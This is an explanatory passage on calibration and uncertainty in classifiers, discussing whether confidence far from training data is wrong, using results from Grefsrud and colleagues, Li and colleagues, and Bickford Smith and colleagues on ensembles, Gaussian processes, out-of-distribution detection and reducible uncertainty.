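With real data, nobody knows the right confidence far from the training examples. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, therefore generated points in a plane from formulas, so the true class probabilities can be calculated exactly from a point's distance r to the centre. They trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, another ensemble with a modified loss, evidential deep learning and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which estimates how densely each class fills the space.

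All six models were fairly well calibrated where there were plenty of data. Far outside this region, at r between 80 and 1,000, the neural networks, including the ensemble, nearly always gave one class a probability close to 1 and showed almost no uncertainty. Replacing the ReLU units with bounded ones helped only sometimes. The Gaussian process stayed near 50% with high uncertainty, as it is designed to.

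Grefsrud and colleagues count this against the networks, since the networks had no data there. But in one of the two main datasets, the formulas put the odds in favour of the more widely spread class at

exp(r/4) / 8,

which is 19 to 1 at r = 20 and about 60 million to 1 at r = 80. The networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the outer part of the test data, and their near-certainty further out was probably correct as well. The Gaussian process was far too cautious. The mixture's probabilities also drifted towards 1 as the training data grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect a numerical fault, although the true probability there is close to 1 too.

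Grefsrud and colleagues ran another experiment that supports their view. They gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' probabilities varied greatly with the network's size, the learning rate and the direction from the centre. The networks were extrapolating a trend that didn't exist. Evidential deep learning gave 50% with some settings, but its estimated uncertainty about that figure was almost zero. The study is deliberately simple, with two features and smooth distributions, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

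### Does distance measure ignorance?

In these experiments, an input at r = 80 is equally far from the data whether or not the trend is real, so its distance doesn't indicate whether extrapolation is safe.

High confidence far from the training data is sometimes safe. An electronic component at 500°C, for example, will almost certainly fail. High confidence is also safe for logistic regression when the true log-odds are linear. The uncertainty in the logit grows with distance, but so does the logit. In the earlier ensemble of logistic regressions, the logits had a standard deviation of 2 at a distance of 20. If they average 20 there, practically all members still agree.

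A classifier can be unreliable even on inputs close to its training data. Labels may be noisy, as with the blurred photographs of cats and dogs. A small change in the input can also change the correct label. For example, an X-ray with a hairline fracture may differ from a healthy one in a few dozen pixels. Feature collapse can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

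Li and colleagues also argue that an input's low density isn't evidence that it came from a different source. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, 0.054. But −2 is about 400 times more likely under the familiar curve than under the unfamiliar one, while 2 is about seven times more likely under the unfamiliar one. Detection depends on this ratio, which nobody can compute from the familiar data alone. In their tests on ImageNet, adding a distance to the softmax confidence didn't help consistently.

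Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace part of the dispute to the word "epistemic", which researchers have defined by density, by variance and by information gain as if these were the same thing. They list the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data among the misleading ones. Their alternative starts from a decision and its loss. Uncertainty is the loss a model expects from its own best action, and the reducible part is

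uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after more data

With the log loss, uncertainty equals entropy. A prediction of 50% for the thermal image has an entropy of 0.69. If a few hundred labelled thermal images would move the prediction to 5% or 95%, the entropy would fall to 0.20, so 0.49 is reducible. For the blurred photograph, more examples would leave the prediction at 50%, so none of its entropy is reducible. The prediction for the component at 500°C has almost no uncertainty to reduce. Distance matters only if it helps to predict how much new data would change the answer, because it is not part of the definition.

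They add that even a sound measure of a model's uncertainty doesn't show how well the model performs. Measuring performance requires labelled outcomes. This also suggests the best defence of distance-based calibration, which is that DAC and ProCal use labelled examples to fit the effect of distance on error. Distance is then one more predictor of error and doesn't have to indicate ignorance, and DAC can set its distance weights to zero if they don't help. Heng and Soh's results support this reading, since separating past errors from past successes cut their error measure for CLIP by about 40% compared with an ordinary distance.

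The defence applies only to inputs for which the fitted relationship still holds. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares two shifts away from the training data. The model continued to perform well when the training examples had covered the region around the class boundary, but its performance deteriorated when they hadn't. A weight fitted to familiar calibration data can't distinguish these cases, but a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting could.
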